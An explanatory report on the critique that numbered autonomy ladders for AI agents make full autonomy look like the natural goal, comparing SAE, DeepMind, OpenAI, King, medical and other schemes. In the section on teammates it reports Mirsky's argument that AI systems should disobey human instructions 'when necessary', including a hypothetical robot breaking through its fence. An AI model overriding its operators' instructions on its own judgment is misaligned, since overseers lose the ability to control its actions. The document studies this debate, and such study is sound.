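# The critique that autonomy ladders make full AI autonomy look like the natural endpoint

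## What autonomy ladders are and what critics say about them

An autonomy ladder sorts systems into ordered, usually numbered, levels by how much they do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a typical one for AI, with five levels named after the user's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the software for help. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the tasks with the software. At Level 3 the software leads, and the user is a consultant, who gives advice and preferences when asked. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whose permission the software needs only in certain risky situations. At Level 5 the user is an observer.

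Critics can accept these descriptions and still object to the numbering. Because the person's role shrinks at every step from 1 to 5, readers tend to assume that the technology is heading for Level 5 and ought to get there, and that a Level 2 system has three steps left to go. They draw this conclusion from the layout, without anyone having argued for it. The endpoint critique, as this report calls it, is the claim that ladders present full autonomy as the natural or proper end of development. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made this critique of an older ten-level scale, an ancestor of the AI ladders, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. "The underlying message is that the goal is full automation/autonomy", he wrote (Shneiderman, 2020).

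### Agents, capability and autonomy

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. From a single request it might search the web, write and run code, and draft a report. The field has not settled on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The wording matters somewhat to the critique because OpenAI's makes independence part of what an agent is. By that definition, a more independent system sounds like more of an agent, and the lower levels sound like agents that fall short. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define agents by their ability to make plans that fit the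 context in unpredictable settings, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

Capability is what a system can do successfully, whether or not anyone lets it do so alone. Permitted autonomy is how far the people who deploy a system let it act without them. A system can have much of one and little of the other. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that performs well on tests but must consult its user before each action, and another that has access only to a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. A low autonomy level therefore does not necessarily mean that a system is weak.

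"Full autonomy", the usual name for the top level, means different things to different writers. For Feng and colleagues, it means that the user can do little more than watch. For Mitchell and colleagues, it means that the system writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance. A second position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), starts from the philosophical sense of the word, in which an autonomous being decides its own goals. A program that tidies a warehouse's records overnight while one person watches could be fully autonomous in the first sense without writing new code or choosing its own goals. An argument against full autonomy in one sense may therefore not apply to the others.

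### From undersea robots to AI agents

Numbered levels come from human-factors engineering, the study of how people and machines share work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and often mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Human divers were close to the depths they could safely reach, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone, so the problem was how to divide control between the operator and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had ten levels, from human control to computer control.

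The scale spread well beyond undersea work. According to Shneiderman, many articles and textbooks, including his own, repeated its one-dimensional form. Its success seems to have puzzled Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

The best-known autonomy ladder is for driving. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued its standard J3016 in January 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines the six SAE levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). Up to Level 2, a human driver does at least part of the driving or supervises it. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can bring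 the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only in the places, times and circumstances its makers designed it for (its operating conditions). A Level 5 system doesn't have that limit and can drive wherever an ordinary skilled driver reasonably could.

The SAE committee took most of this from a 2013 German scheme and added Level 5, the level that critics of driving ladders find most troublesome. SAE International also discourages the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", but this has had little effect on how others talk about the levels.

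Liu and colleagues name two successors for AI: "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as versatile as a person), and the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. Researchers who automate laboratories have also adopted the form. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, uses the phrase "autonomy ladder" for a scheme of three rungs: tool, analyst and scientist. The scheme's stated merit is that it assigns a particular rung to a given system or roadmap milestone, and using it for milestones makes the ladder part of a plan.

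### An order, a forecast and a goal

People can read a numbered ladder as an ordering, in which Level 4 involves people less than Level 3 does. They can also read it as a forecast that Level 4 will come next, or as a goal, with Level 4 better than Level 3.

A scale can rank things without implying that they will move up it or that higher levels are better. The Beaufort scale, for example, ranks wind force from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and its numbers indicate only strength. A force 8 gale may strengthen to force 9 or die down by evening, and sailors don't consider a hurricane better than a gale.

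Some other familiar scales imply more than an order. School years imply a forecast, since pupils in year 3 normally go on to year 4, and hotel stars imply a ranking of quality. The numerals look the same in each case, so a newcomer to an autonomy ladder has to guess which sort of scale it is. Autonomy levels also differ from wind strengths in a way that favours the critics, because people build the systems being classified. A company can set out to move its product from Level 3 to Level 4, raise money for the attempt and announce the result. The comparison with wind shows that an order does not logically imply a goal, but how often people make that inference anyway is an empirical question.

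A forecast is also different from a goal. Someone may want a car that can drive anywhere but doubt that anyone will ever make one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, predict that the spread of agents will make users less and less able to oversee them unless developers and deployers change course. They present this forecast of movement up the ladder as a warning.

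An ordered scale can even serve as a hazard scale, on which higher levels call for tighter controls. Liu and colleagues include the five user roles in a tool that helps organisations sort their own agents by risk. Levels 1 and 2 map to low risk and Levels 3 and 4 to medium, while any agent at Level 5 goes into the highest tier, even if it looks harmless on the tool's other measures.

Critics object to a reading of autonomy ladders that philosophers would call teleological, meaning that it orders a process by an end the process is supposed to move towards. Calling an acorn an unfinished oak is teleological because it describes the acorn by what it has yet to become. SAE International's definitions rule out the equivalent in driving, so it is a mistake to call even a very capable Level 3 feature a "partial" Level 4 feature. The endpoint critique is essentially a suspicion that people talk and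 plan this way anyway.

### The critique in four steps

Spelled out, the critique runs as follows.

1. Ladders order systems by how little people do.
2. Readers take that order as a route and a ranking.
3. That reading influences what gets built.
4. Full autonomy is not, in general, a good destination.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. In Mitchell and colleagues' ladder, each higher level means less input from the user and less code from the developer. The top SAE levels fit less well, because a person does no driving at either Level 4 or Level 5 while the system is engaged, and the two levels differ only in where the car can go. But the step is hard to dispute as a description of ladders in general.

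Step 2 is a claim about readers, and the evidence for it is mixed. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports a "prevailing assumption" among researchers and practitioners that complete independence should be the ultimate goal for agents. But this is an opponent's account, and it attributes the assumption to the recent success of language models and does not mention numbered levels. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) is more direct evidence. It recommends that agents move in stages from assisting people towards autonomy, on the model of driving systems, with people stepping in less as the agents prove predictable. This is plainly a route, but a milder one than the critique would suggest, since it leads to "governed autonomy" and people keep their oversight of risky or ambiguous cases. In 2012, a report by the US Defense Science Board,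 which advises the Pentagon, judged levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development roadmap, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. The board probably would not have rejected that use if nobody had tried it.

The causal claim in step 3 is harder to support than the earlier steps. Shneiderman asserts that designers overlooked designs with plenty of both human control and computer automation because they thought they had to choose a point on a line between the two. But other things also encourage automation. Feng and colleagues observe that work on agents keeps concentrating on automating tasks, and they suspect that benchmarks are partly to blame, because the standard tests score whether an agent finishes a task by itself. The prospect of saving on wages would presumably favour automation even without ladders. To establish step 3, a critic has to find decisions that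 the ladder itself changed.

Step 4 is a value judgement, and its qualifier "in general" is important. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a ladder for large research facilities shared by many teams, rates its own top level an unacceptable risk in such places. But Shneiderman accepts full computer control for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, where a person has no time to act. Some researchers openly argue for going much further. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, looks forward to machines that automate the scientific method because they could make science faster, cheaper and more reproducible, though he concedes that they could also automate error. The defensible version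 of step 4 is therefore that full autonomy must be justified task by task, and that its position at the top of a ladder does not justify it.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Mitchell and colleagues accept step 4 and argue for it with their own five-level ladder, so one can oppose full autonomy without objecting to ladders. Someone who thinks full autonomy is a good goal can accept steps 1 to 3 and conclude that ladders lead to the right place. If step 3 is false, and engineers would have built the same systems anyway, the teleological reading might still mislead buyers and regulators about those systems.

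Defenders of autonomy ladders mainly reply that levels only describe systems and that developers can choose the degree of autonomy for each deployment. The first reply targets step 2. SAE International makes it when it denies that its numbers imply relative merit (a goal) or order of deployment (a forecast). The second comes from Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a "deliberate design decision" separate from capability. On their view, the levels are closer to options than to stages, and a developer with a very capable agent may choose Level 2 and stay there.

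## Whether the ladders themselves name full autonomy as the goal

The reply that levels only describe systems can be partly checked against the text published with each ladder. This text usually explains what the levels are for, and in many cases it also comments on the top one. Its wording bears directly on step 1 of the critique because it defines what changes from one level to the next. It bears less directly on step 2, which concerns readers, because readers may infer a goal that the text disclaims. But some readers are researchers who later summarise or adapt the ladder in their own papers, and those papers record how they understood it.

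### Google DeepMind's two scales

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, makes the most careful attempt to separate autonomy from progress. It proposes two scales, the first of which grades performance. A Level 1 system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, a Level 2 system at least matches the median skilled adult, and Levels 3 and 4 begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A Level 5 system outperforms everyone. Narrow and general systems are graded separately. The paper's 2023 ratings put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 among narrow systems, and ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 among general ones.

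The second scale grades autonomy by the AI's role in a task. At Level 0, people work without AI. The AI is a tool at Level 1, a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. At Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while people guide it or take on sub-tasks. Level 5 is "AI as an Agent", which the authors describe as "fully autonomous AI". Step 1 holds for this scale but not for the first, because a system's percentile does not depend on whether a person takes part.

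The paper relates the two scales by saying that "increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." An interaction paradigm is a way for people and AI to work together, such as the AI acting as a consultant or a collaborator. A more capable model makes more of these available, and designers and users then choose one after weighing safety and other considerations. The level they choose "need not be the maximum achievable".

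The main example in "Levels of AGI" is driving. Even when Level 5 cars are common, people will have reasons to use a car with no automation. They may need one for driving lessons or tests, some people simply like to drive, and the sensors may fail in extreme weather. By the same reasoning, a company might build AGI and decide not to let it act alone, or allow it more autonomy in some circumstances than in others. The paper also cites Shneiderman, the critic of the older ten-level scale, and describes its position as compatible with his.

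The endpoint critique is wrong about this autonomy scale if it claims that Morris and colleagues recommend full autonomy. They treat the levels as options and list example risks for every level that involves AI. For the top level, these risks include misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) and the concentration of power.

"Levels of AGI" could still lead a hurried reader to think that full autonomy is the goal. Its performance scale has a direction. The title refers to progress on a path, and the paper calls human-level intelligence a "north-star goal" for many in the field. One of its principles is to focus on the path to AGI and "not a Single Endpoint", but this means that several thresholds along the way deserve attention, not that the path has no destination. The paper also describes performance and autonomy as correlated, so a reader who thinks capability has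 a destination may well assume that autonomy has one too.

The word "unlock" also implies a prediction. For each autonomy level, "Levels of AGI" estimates how capable a system must be before people could possibly, or would likely, deploy and adopt it successfully in that role. It rates fully autonomous AI as likely once general systems reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults. This forecast about adoption is compatible with the paper's point about choice, because people may adopt full autonomy for some tasks and refuse it for others. The caveat about the maximum is in the caption of the table that holds these estimates, where even someone skimming would probably see it.

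The definition of the top level makes it look more attractive than full autonomy as such, because it includes good behaviour. Morris and colleagues write that a Level 5 agent, as they implicitly define it, can act in an aligned fashion without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. An AI that ran unsupervised and behaved badly would therefore not quite qualify. This definition fits awkwardly with the list of risks, which includes misalignment.

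### From "unlocked" to "achieved"

Lassiter and Bent leave out such a caveat in their 2026 survey of definitions and measures of AI agents. They write that Morris and colleagues suggest that "higher levels of autonomy are achieved as AGI capabilities progress". Morris and colleagues wrote "unlocked", not "achieved", and added in the same sentence that lower levels may remain desirable for particular tasks even as AI advances.

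The small change of verb from "unlocked" to "achieved" removes a decision. If greater capability unlocks a level, somebody still has to choose whether to use it, whereas a level achieved as capability progresses arrives without anyone choosing it. This turns a description of options into a forecast. "Achieved" also suggests success, which "unlocked" mostly doesn't.

Two other omissions have a similar effect. Lassiter and Bent's version of the scale starts at Level 1, leaving out the "No AI" level, whose importance Morris and colleagues emphasise. Lassiter and Bent's prose also gives example risks for Levels 1 to 4 but none for Level 5. Someone who knew the scale only from this summary would not see that using no AI is an option, or learn of any risk specific to Level 5.

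Lassiter and Bent do not advocate full autonomy. They report the view of Feng, McDonald and Zhang that developers can design autonomy independently of capability, and they warn that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. Their paraphrase probably turned an order of levels into a forecast because they were condensing dozens of schemes into one survey. Still, the survey was intended to clear up confusion about agents, which suggests that writers can make this mistake without being especially enthusiastic about automation. One paraphrase cannot show how common the mistake is.

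### OpenAI's five levels

In early July 2024, OpenAI's leaders presented five levels of AI to staff at a company meeting. Bloomberg soon reported them, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described them in Fortune as a system for tracking the company's progress towards AGI. Level 1 is chatbots. Level 2 "reasoners" solve problems about as well as people do, Level 3 agents take actions, and Level 4 "innovators" help with invention. Level 5, "organizations", is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and thought it was close to Level 2.

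The company said in a post on X on 23 July that it was developing the levels "to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress", and it called them a work in progress.

The levels differ in the kind of work an AI can do. None of the five definitions includes how much people take part, so step 1 does not strictly hold for this ladder. An AI that could do the work of an insurance company would meet the definition of Level 5 even if human directors approved every important decision.

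Readers still have some reason to connect these levels with autonomy. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so autonomy is part of the goal towards which the levels measure progress. But that definition comes from the charter, which OpenAI adopted in 2018, six years before the levels. None of the five levels is called AGI, which is why Goldman's headline also included the question of where AGI was.

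In remarks reported in *5 Steps That OpenAI Thinks Will Lead to Artificial Intelligence Running a Company* (2024), Columbia Business School professor Olivier Toubia said OpenAI's levels look more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a roadmap to AGI. He pointed out that the stages, apart from reasoning, concern business uses more than science. As he understood the term, an agent might stand in for an employee who is away for a few days, which people would welcome. But "based on the next steps", he concluded, the goal is to replace the employee altogether. He worried that OpenAI had revealed more of its ambitions than it intended by making "organizations" the final level, and he thought managers and even founders should take note.

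Toubia's reasoning illustrates step 2 of the critique, because he infers the purpose of Level 3 from Levels 4 and 5. His remarks are fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI wants, since the order of a list cannot establish an intention and he cites nothing else the company wrote. They are better evidence of how a ladder strikes an informed reader from outside AI research.

Griffin (2024), in *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies*, repeated Toubia's remarks and went further, writing that AI will in future build, run and operate "fully autonomous companies". OpenAI's wording doesn't include "fully autonomous" or the headline's promise that one step will lead to the next. However, Griffin is a futurist who, by his own account, had been predicting AI-run companies for about a decade, so the levels probably confirmed an expectation he already held.

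Another objection is that OpenAI's levels are five separate applications of AI rather than stages. Someone could want a chatbot, a research aid and an automated back office for unrelated reasons, and a chatbot is not an incomplete version of an organisation. Toubia offered some evidence for this when he observed that innovators, OpenAI's Level 4, were in some ways already here, because people were using ChatGPT to think of product ideas and write the code for them. Yet OpenAI did not think that AI had reached Level 3. If a Level 4 use can arrive before Level 3 does, the numbering does not reliably show the order in which these uses will arrive.

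The two objections are hard to hold together, because Toubia's worry depends on each level preparing for the next. If the levels are merely separate applications, they are not a plan for replacing anybody, but they are also a poor way to track progress, which is why OpenAI numbered them.

OpenAI's later statements are more explicit about the role of people. OpenAI now lists among its three main goals an automated AI researcher that increasingly automates research "while remaining steerable, accountable, and connected to people". It expects that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research in tandem with its own staff. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its headline from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both statements came after the ladder and help the company's reputation, so they reveal little about what its leaders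 had in mind in July 2024. They do confirm that OpenAI openly pursues extensive automation and says it will stop short of total automation. Critics of that goal can quote it directly instead of inferring it from the levels.

### Levels for teammates and for scientists

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of vehicle autonomy to AI systems that work alongside people. The levels differ in how freely the system makes decisions without its human teammate. A Level 0 factory arm repeats a fixed sequence of motions even if the part is missing. A Level 1 grammar checker suggests corrections, and a Level 2 robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help after an interruption. At Level 3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At Level 4, a warehouse robot runs continuously inside its fence, but supervisors can override it.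 Level 5 is full autonomy "in all conditions". Mirsky's example is a digital agronomist that plans planting, irrigation and harvests, and revises its own long-term strategy, without requiring human oversight.

Mirsky does recommend moving up from the bottom of the ladder. Mirsky argues that most cooperative AI is too obedient, and that a good teammate, like a trained guide dog, should refuse an order to walk into traffic, so AI systems should act with more autonomy "when necessary". Mirsky also sometimes writes as if the top level is to be expected, saying that the need for a person in the loop diminishes once systems achieve full autonomy, and then discussing what may happen "even before reaching this stage".

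But the guide dog, Mirsky's model of good behaviour, sits well below the top of the ladder. Mirsky rates its refusal to cross at Level 2, and its pulling the handler clear of an obstacle at Level 3. Disobedience becomes more drastic at Level 4, where a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At Level 5 there are no human instructions to override, so an agent could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission. A case for better teamwork gives little support to a level at which nobody on the team can instruct the machine. The critique therefore applies to Mirsky's choice of words and general preference for more autonomy than today's assistants have, but Mirsky does not recommend Level 5.

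King, who supports automating science, sorts AI scientists into levels from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene in the research. At Level 0, AI only performs the calculations and searches people ask for. A Level 3 system chooses and runs experiments on a question people have set, and a Level 4 system pursues a whole research programme within a broad field people have defined. At Level 5, AI can identify important problems, invent concepts and methods, and produce knowledge without human intervention in the process of discovery.

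King is also unusually clear that the levels "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". A Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work, and people may keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He thus rejects reading the levels as a ranking, as SAE International does when it denies that its numbers imply relative merit.

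The disclaimer is less effective against reading the levels as a route, because King introduces them with the sentence "Progress should be described using one autonomy framework", in a chapter titled as a roadmap. If progress means moving up the levels, a laboratory makes progress by removing the last human checkpoint but not by making its Level 3 system twice as reliable. King seems to count more as progress than the framework measures. The near-term milestones in the same chapter mostly concern dependability, such as extracting claims accurately from the literature and recovering from failed experiments, and the proposed design includes interfaces through which human scientists set objectives and intervene.

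King also openly endorses the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Readers can dispute that wider goal on its merits without having to infer it from the ladder's numbering.

### Ladders with a named destination

*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does treat full autonomy as the endpoint, as the critique alleges. The paper, by a different team from the one that proposed the five user roles, defines three levels of AGI to establish "a clear trajectory along which we can advance our technology". Level 1, "Embryonic AGI", matches or beats people on particular benchmarks and assists them in some fields. Level 2, "Superhuman AGI", can replace people in real-world tasks and complete them "without any human intervention", though people still have to build and improve the system. Level 3, "Ultimate AGI", improves itself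 without human intervention once it has a goal, even a vague one.

The authors call Level 3 "the pinnacle of AGI development", and their abstract offers a roadmap for reaching it. They concede that it is idealised and possibly unattainable. This weakens the forecast, but Level 3 remains a goal because people can pursue an ideal they never expect to reach. When discussing transport, the authors similarly call full automation "the end level of self-driving", at which drivers can free themselves completely from the duty of driving.

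The checklist that accompanies the three levels ranks them by definition. Higher levels have every desirable feature of the lower ones, and only Level 3 has them all, including creativity, empathy and strong alignment with the values of individuals and society. By these definitions, the most independent system also treats people best. That may turn out to be true of some future AI, but the checklist cannot establish that capability, independence and good conduct go together. The paper also states that alignment becomes more important at Level 3, which suggests that a system could reach that level without it.

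Feng, Jin and colleagues credit the six principles of Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind as their inspiration, and one of those principles is to avoid a single endpoint. They kept the idea of levels but merged performance and independence into one scale with a pinnacle at the top. This removed the choice of how much autonomy to allow at a given level of capability. They presented the change openly, as their own proposal.

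*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 studies of AI agents in medicine, mostly in medical imaging. Its three levels follow the direction given in its subtitle, *Scaling Medical Agents from Assistance to Autonomy*. At Level 1, the agent drafts a report or marks a possible finding, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, the agent divides up a task and uses specialised tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At Level 3, the agent runs the whole process, from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up, and calls in a person only for exceptions.

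The survey ties these levels to a measure of how ready an agent is for real clinical use:

Readiness(A) ≈ f(N, D, |E|)

Here A is the agent, N is the number and arrangement of the agents working together, D is the depth of the cycle in which they reason, act and check their results, and |E| is the range and quality of the tools and data available to them. The equation itself only lists what readiness depends on. According to the explanation of it, "readiness rises from assisted through cooperative to autonomous" as the last three quantities grow together. On this account, greater autonomy is a sign of greater readiness.

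Their own chapter on deployment suggests otherwise. They report that commercial products mostly take notes during consultations and sort cases by urgency, because the time saved is easy to measure and the liability is limited, whereas an autonomous diagnosis is harder to reverse. Hospitals are buying systems for fairly modest roles, and no system had fully reached Level 3 when they wrote. A reliable note-taker that a hospital already uses is more ready, in the ordinary sense of the word, than an autonomous diagnostic system that no hospital can yet trust.

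Zhu and colleagues do not rely on the numbering alone, however, and argue that autonomous screening could bring expert-level interpretation to places that have no radiologist, provided that reliability and regulation keep pace. They also warn that autonomy "multiplies the cost of every failure mode", because an agent may act on an early mistake before anyone notices it. The "destination" they describe is an aspiration that does not quite match Level 3, an agent that keeps improving through its experience in the clinic, within safeguards. The medical ladder does therefore present autonomy as the way forward, but a critic would have to answer the argument about patients without radiologists as well as object to the framing.

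### Which ladders the critique fits

The table sets the six schemes side by side. For Morris and colleagues it shows the autonomy scale only.

| Ladder | What changes from level to level | Top level | What the authors write about reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role beside a person | "Fully autonomous AI" | A choice; the highest available level may be the wrong one |
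| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of work an AI can do | AI that can do an organisation's work | The levels track progress; the charter names AGI as the goal |
| Mirsky | Freedom to decide without a human teammate | Full autonomy in all conditions | More autonomy "when necessary" |
| King | Human intervention in research | Open-ended discovery without human intervention | The levels describe progress but do not measure merit |
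| Feng, Jin and colleagues | Capability and independence together | Self-improvement without human intervention | The "pinnacle", possibly unattainable |
| Zhu and colleagues | The clinician's control over decisions | Whole clinical workflows, with people for exceptions | A long-term direction, on the way to self-improving agents |

Step 1 holds for the ladders compared here, with OpenAI's as the one clear exception. The AGI levels of Feng, Jin and colleagues are a mixed case, in which people's involvement falls as many other things rise. Step 1 also holds for the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the SAE levels.

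The ladders differ more sharply on step 2. The critique fits Feng, Jin and colleagues almost completely. It also fits the medical survey, though the survey includes reasons for its direction. It fits King's and Mirsky's wording better than their considered views. It does not fit the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues or two of the ladders from the previous section. Mitchell and colleagues use their ladder to argue against its top level, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang present theirs as a set of design choices. "Levels merely describe" is therefore false as a general claim about texts, and so is the claim that autonomy ladders as such name full autonomy as the goal.

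Defenders of the descriptive reply also have to explain why authors include a top level that no existing system occupies. Morris and colleagues listed fully autonomous assistants as "not yet unlocked", and Lassiter and Bent remark that taxonomies include fully autonomous agents even though none are in operation. Such a level cannot describe an existing system the way force 12 on the Beaufort scale describes actual storms. Authors may include it simply to complete the classification, or to help regulators prepare for a danger before it arrives. But "not yet" implies a prediction, which an author can easily make without noticing.

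The ladders that invite readers to see full autonomy as the goal use a single scale for both autonomy and something people want more of: progress in King, readiness in Zhu and colleagues, and the level of AGI in Feng, Jin and colleagues. If a developer improves a system while keeping people in charge, such a scale has no way to record the improvement. Morris and colleagues' ladder can record it, because it allows performance to rise while autonomy stays the same.

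## Why some researchers reject a single scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from performance, but they still put autonomy on a single scale. Some researchers object to this because the word covers at least two different things. If they are right, a ladder has no single quantity to measure, and it is unclear what counts as "more autonomy". This is a problem both for people who treat the top level as a goal and for critics who accuse ladders of promoting "full autonomy", because both need the term to have a definite meaning.

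### Two meanings of autonomy

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage alone. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Neither guarantees the other, since a region may govern itself and still import most of its food.

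A machine's self-sufficiency is a kind of capability, and its self-directedness is close to permitted autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues put self-sufficiency and self-directedness on the two axes of a chart and name a typical problem for each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in situations it can't handle | Poor understanding: the machine manages alone, but people can't tell what it is doing or why |
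| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do the job, but people don't let it |

Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been very costly, so a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Calling this under-reliance implies that NASA made a mistake, which is debatable. Nobody can go and rescue a rover on Mars, so close supervision may have been worth the engineers' salaries.

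A ladder based on human involvement would still rank the rovers as low as a crude machine that could do nothing without its operators. The rovers needed only permission to do more on their own, not the better engineering that the crude machine needs.

A ladder's highest levels would be in the top right corner, and Bradshaw and colleagues find a problem there too, which coauthor David Woods calls "strong silent automation". A machine may do its job well, but if the people around it can't predict what it will do next or when it will finish, they can't work with it.

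Bradshaw and colleagues still include a direction of progress in this chart. They describe the designer's main challenge as moving up the diagonal, from the burden corner towards the top right, while keeping the two quantities in balance. They also call teamwork between machines and people "the inevitable next leap forward", which is about as teleological as anything in the ladders. Their chart adds two ways a designer can go wrong, by giving a machine too much freedom for its abilities or too little.

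### Systems that a ladder cannot rank

With two quantities, some pairs of systems have no natural order. Suppose that system A scores 4 for self-sufficiency and 1 for self-directedness, system B scores 1 and 4, and system C scores 4 and 4. C is at least as autonomous as A and B in both senses, but A and B have no order until someone decides how much each quantity should count. Mathematicians call such an ordering a partial order. Anyone who places A and B on a ladder makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. Bradshaw and colleagues write that levels "aren't consistently ordinal".

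A ladder can avoid the objection that autonomy has two senses by measuring only one of them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels do this, because their definition of autonomy concerns only self-directedness.

A stronger objection to a single scale is that one system usually does many things at once. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a 2013 report about several airlines that wrote explicit levels of automation into their cockpit policies. After some experience, the airlines concluded that the policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, so an aircraft with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off is not at a higher or lower level than one with the reverse. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose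 whatever combination suited the situation.

In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), who works at the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes a similar point about the SAE levels by counting possible designs. He starts with three driving tasks: controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for failures, which makes six. Each of these may or may not include checking that conditions are suitable, which makes twelve, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If a designer could give each of the 24 to either the driver or the computer, there would be 2²⁴ possible designs, or nearly 17 million. Most would be absurd, but six levels still leave out many designs.

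The levels can still be in the right order despite this loss of detail. At SAE Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it controls both, so Level 2 is more automated. But two Level 1 cars may automate different things, and you can't tell which from the number. Kaliardos accepts that the scheme may be good enough for describing cars, and objects mainly when officials use levels to prescribe something. For example, an advisory committee on drones appeared to recommend that levels of automation determine what qualifications a pilot needs. Kaliardos thinks such a decision should depend on what specifically the pilot and the software each do.

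### The substitution myth

Bradshaw and colleagues also criticize the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. This belief makes moving up a level seem simple. Ladders can encourage it because each step seems to move work from the person to the machine, so that the person just has less to do.

In practice, automation often gives people different work to do. A household robot may do many jobs "on its own", but its owner has to set its goals, monitor its progress and control it. Bradshaw and colleagues list other promised benefits of automation that differ from what people experience. Automation is supposed to free people's attention, but it often gives them more to keep track of. They may need less of their old knowledge, but they need new skills. When a decision does reach them, they may not know enough about what has happened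 so far to make it well. Even the time saved tends to disappear, because organisations respond to an improvement by demanding more or faster work.

The idea that automation still needs people is much older than this article. Bainbridge (1983) quotes a 1975 observation that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them.

The substitution myth complicates step 1 of the endpoint critique, which says that ladders order systems by how little people do. Ladders mostly rank systems by what people do during the task itself. A high-level system might need no operator but several engineers to maintain it, or someone who used to write reports might now spend the day checking them. The top level therefore doesn't necessarily involve the least human work.

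Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. They also expected machine agents to remain limited in their generality for the foreseeable future, which now looks wrong, since a single AI model can write software, summarise medical papers and plan a holiday. But their objection to the substitution myth doesn't depend on machines being weak. Handing work to a very capable machine still changes what people have to do, just as hiring a brilliant assistant changes a manager's job.

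### The Pentagon's advisers on roadmaps

Bradshaw and colleagues were responding partly to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board did not oppose autonomy. The Pentagon had asked it how to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions, and the board complained that the armed services were neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

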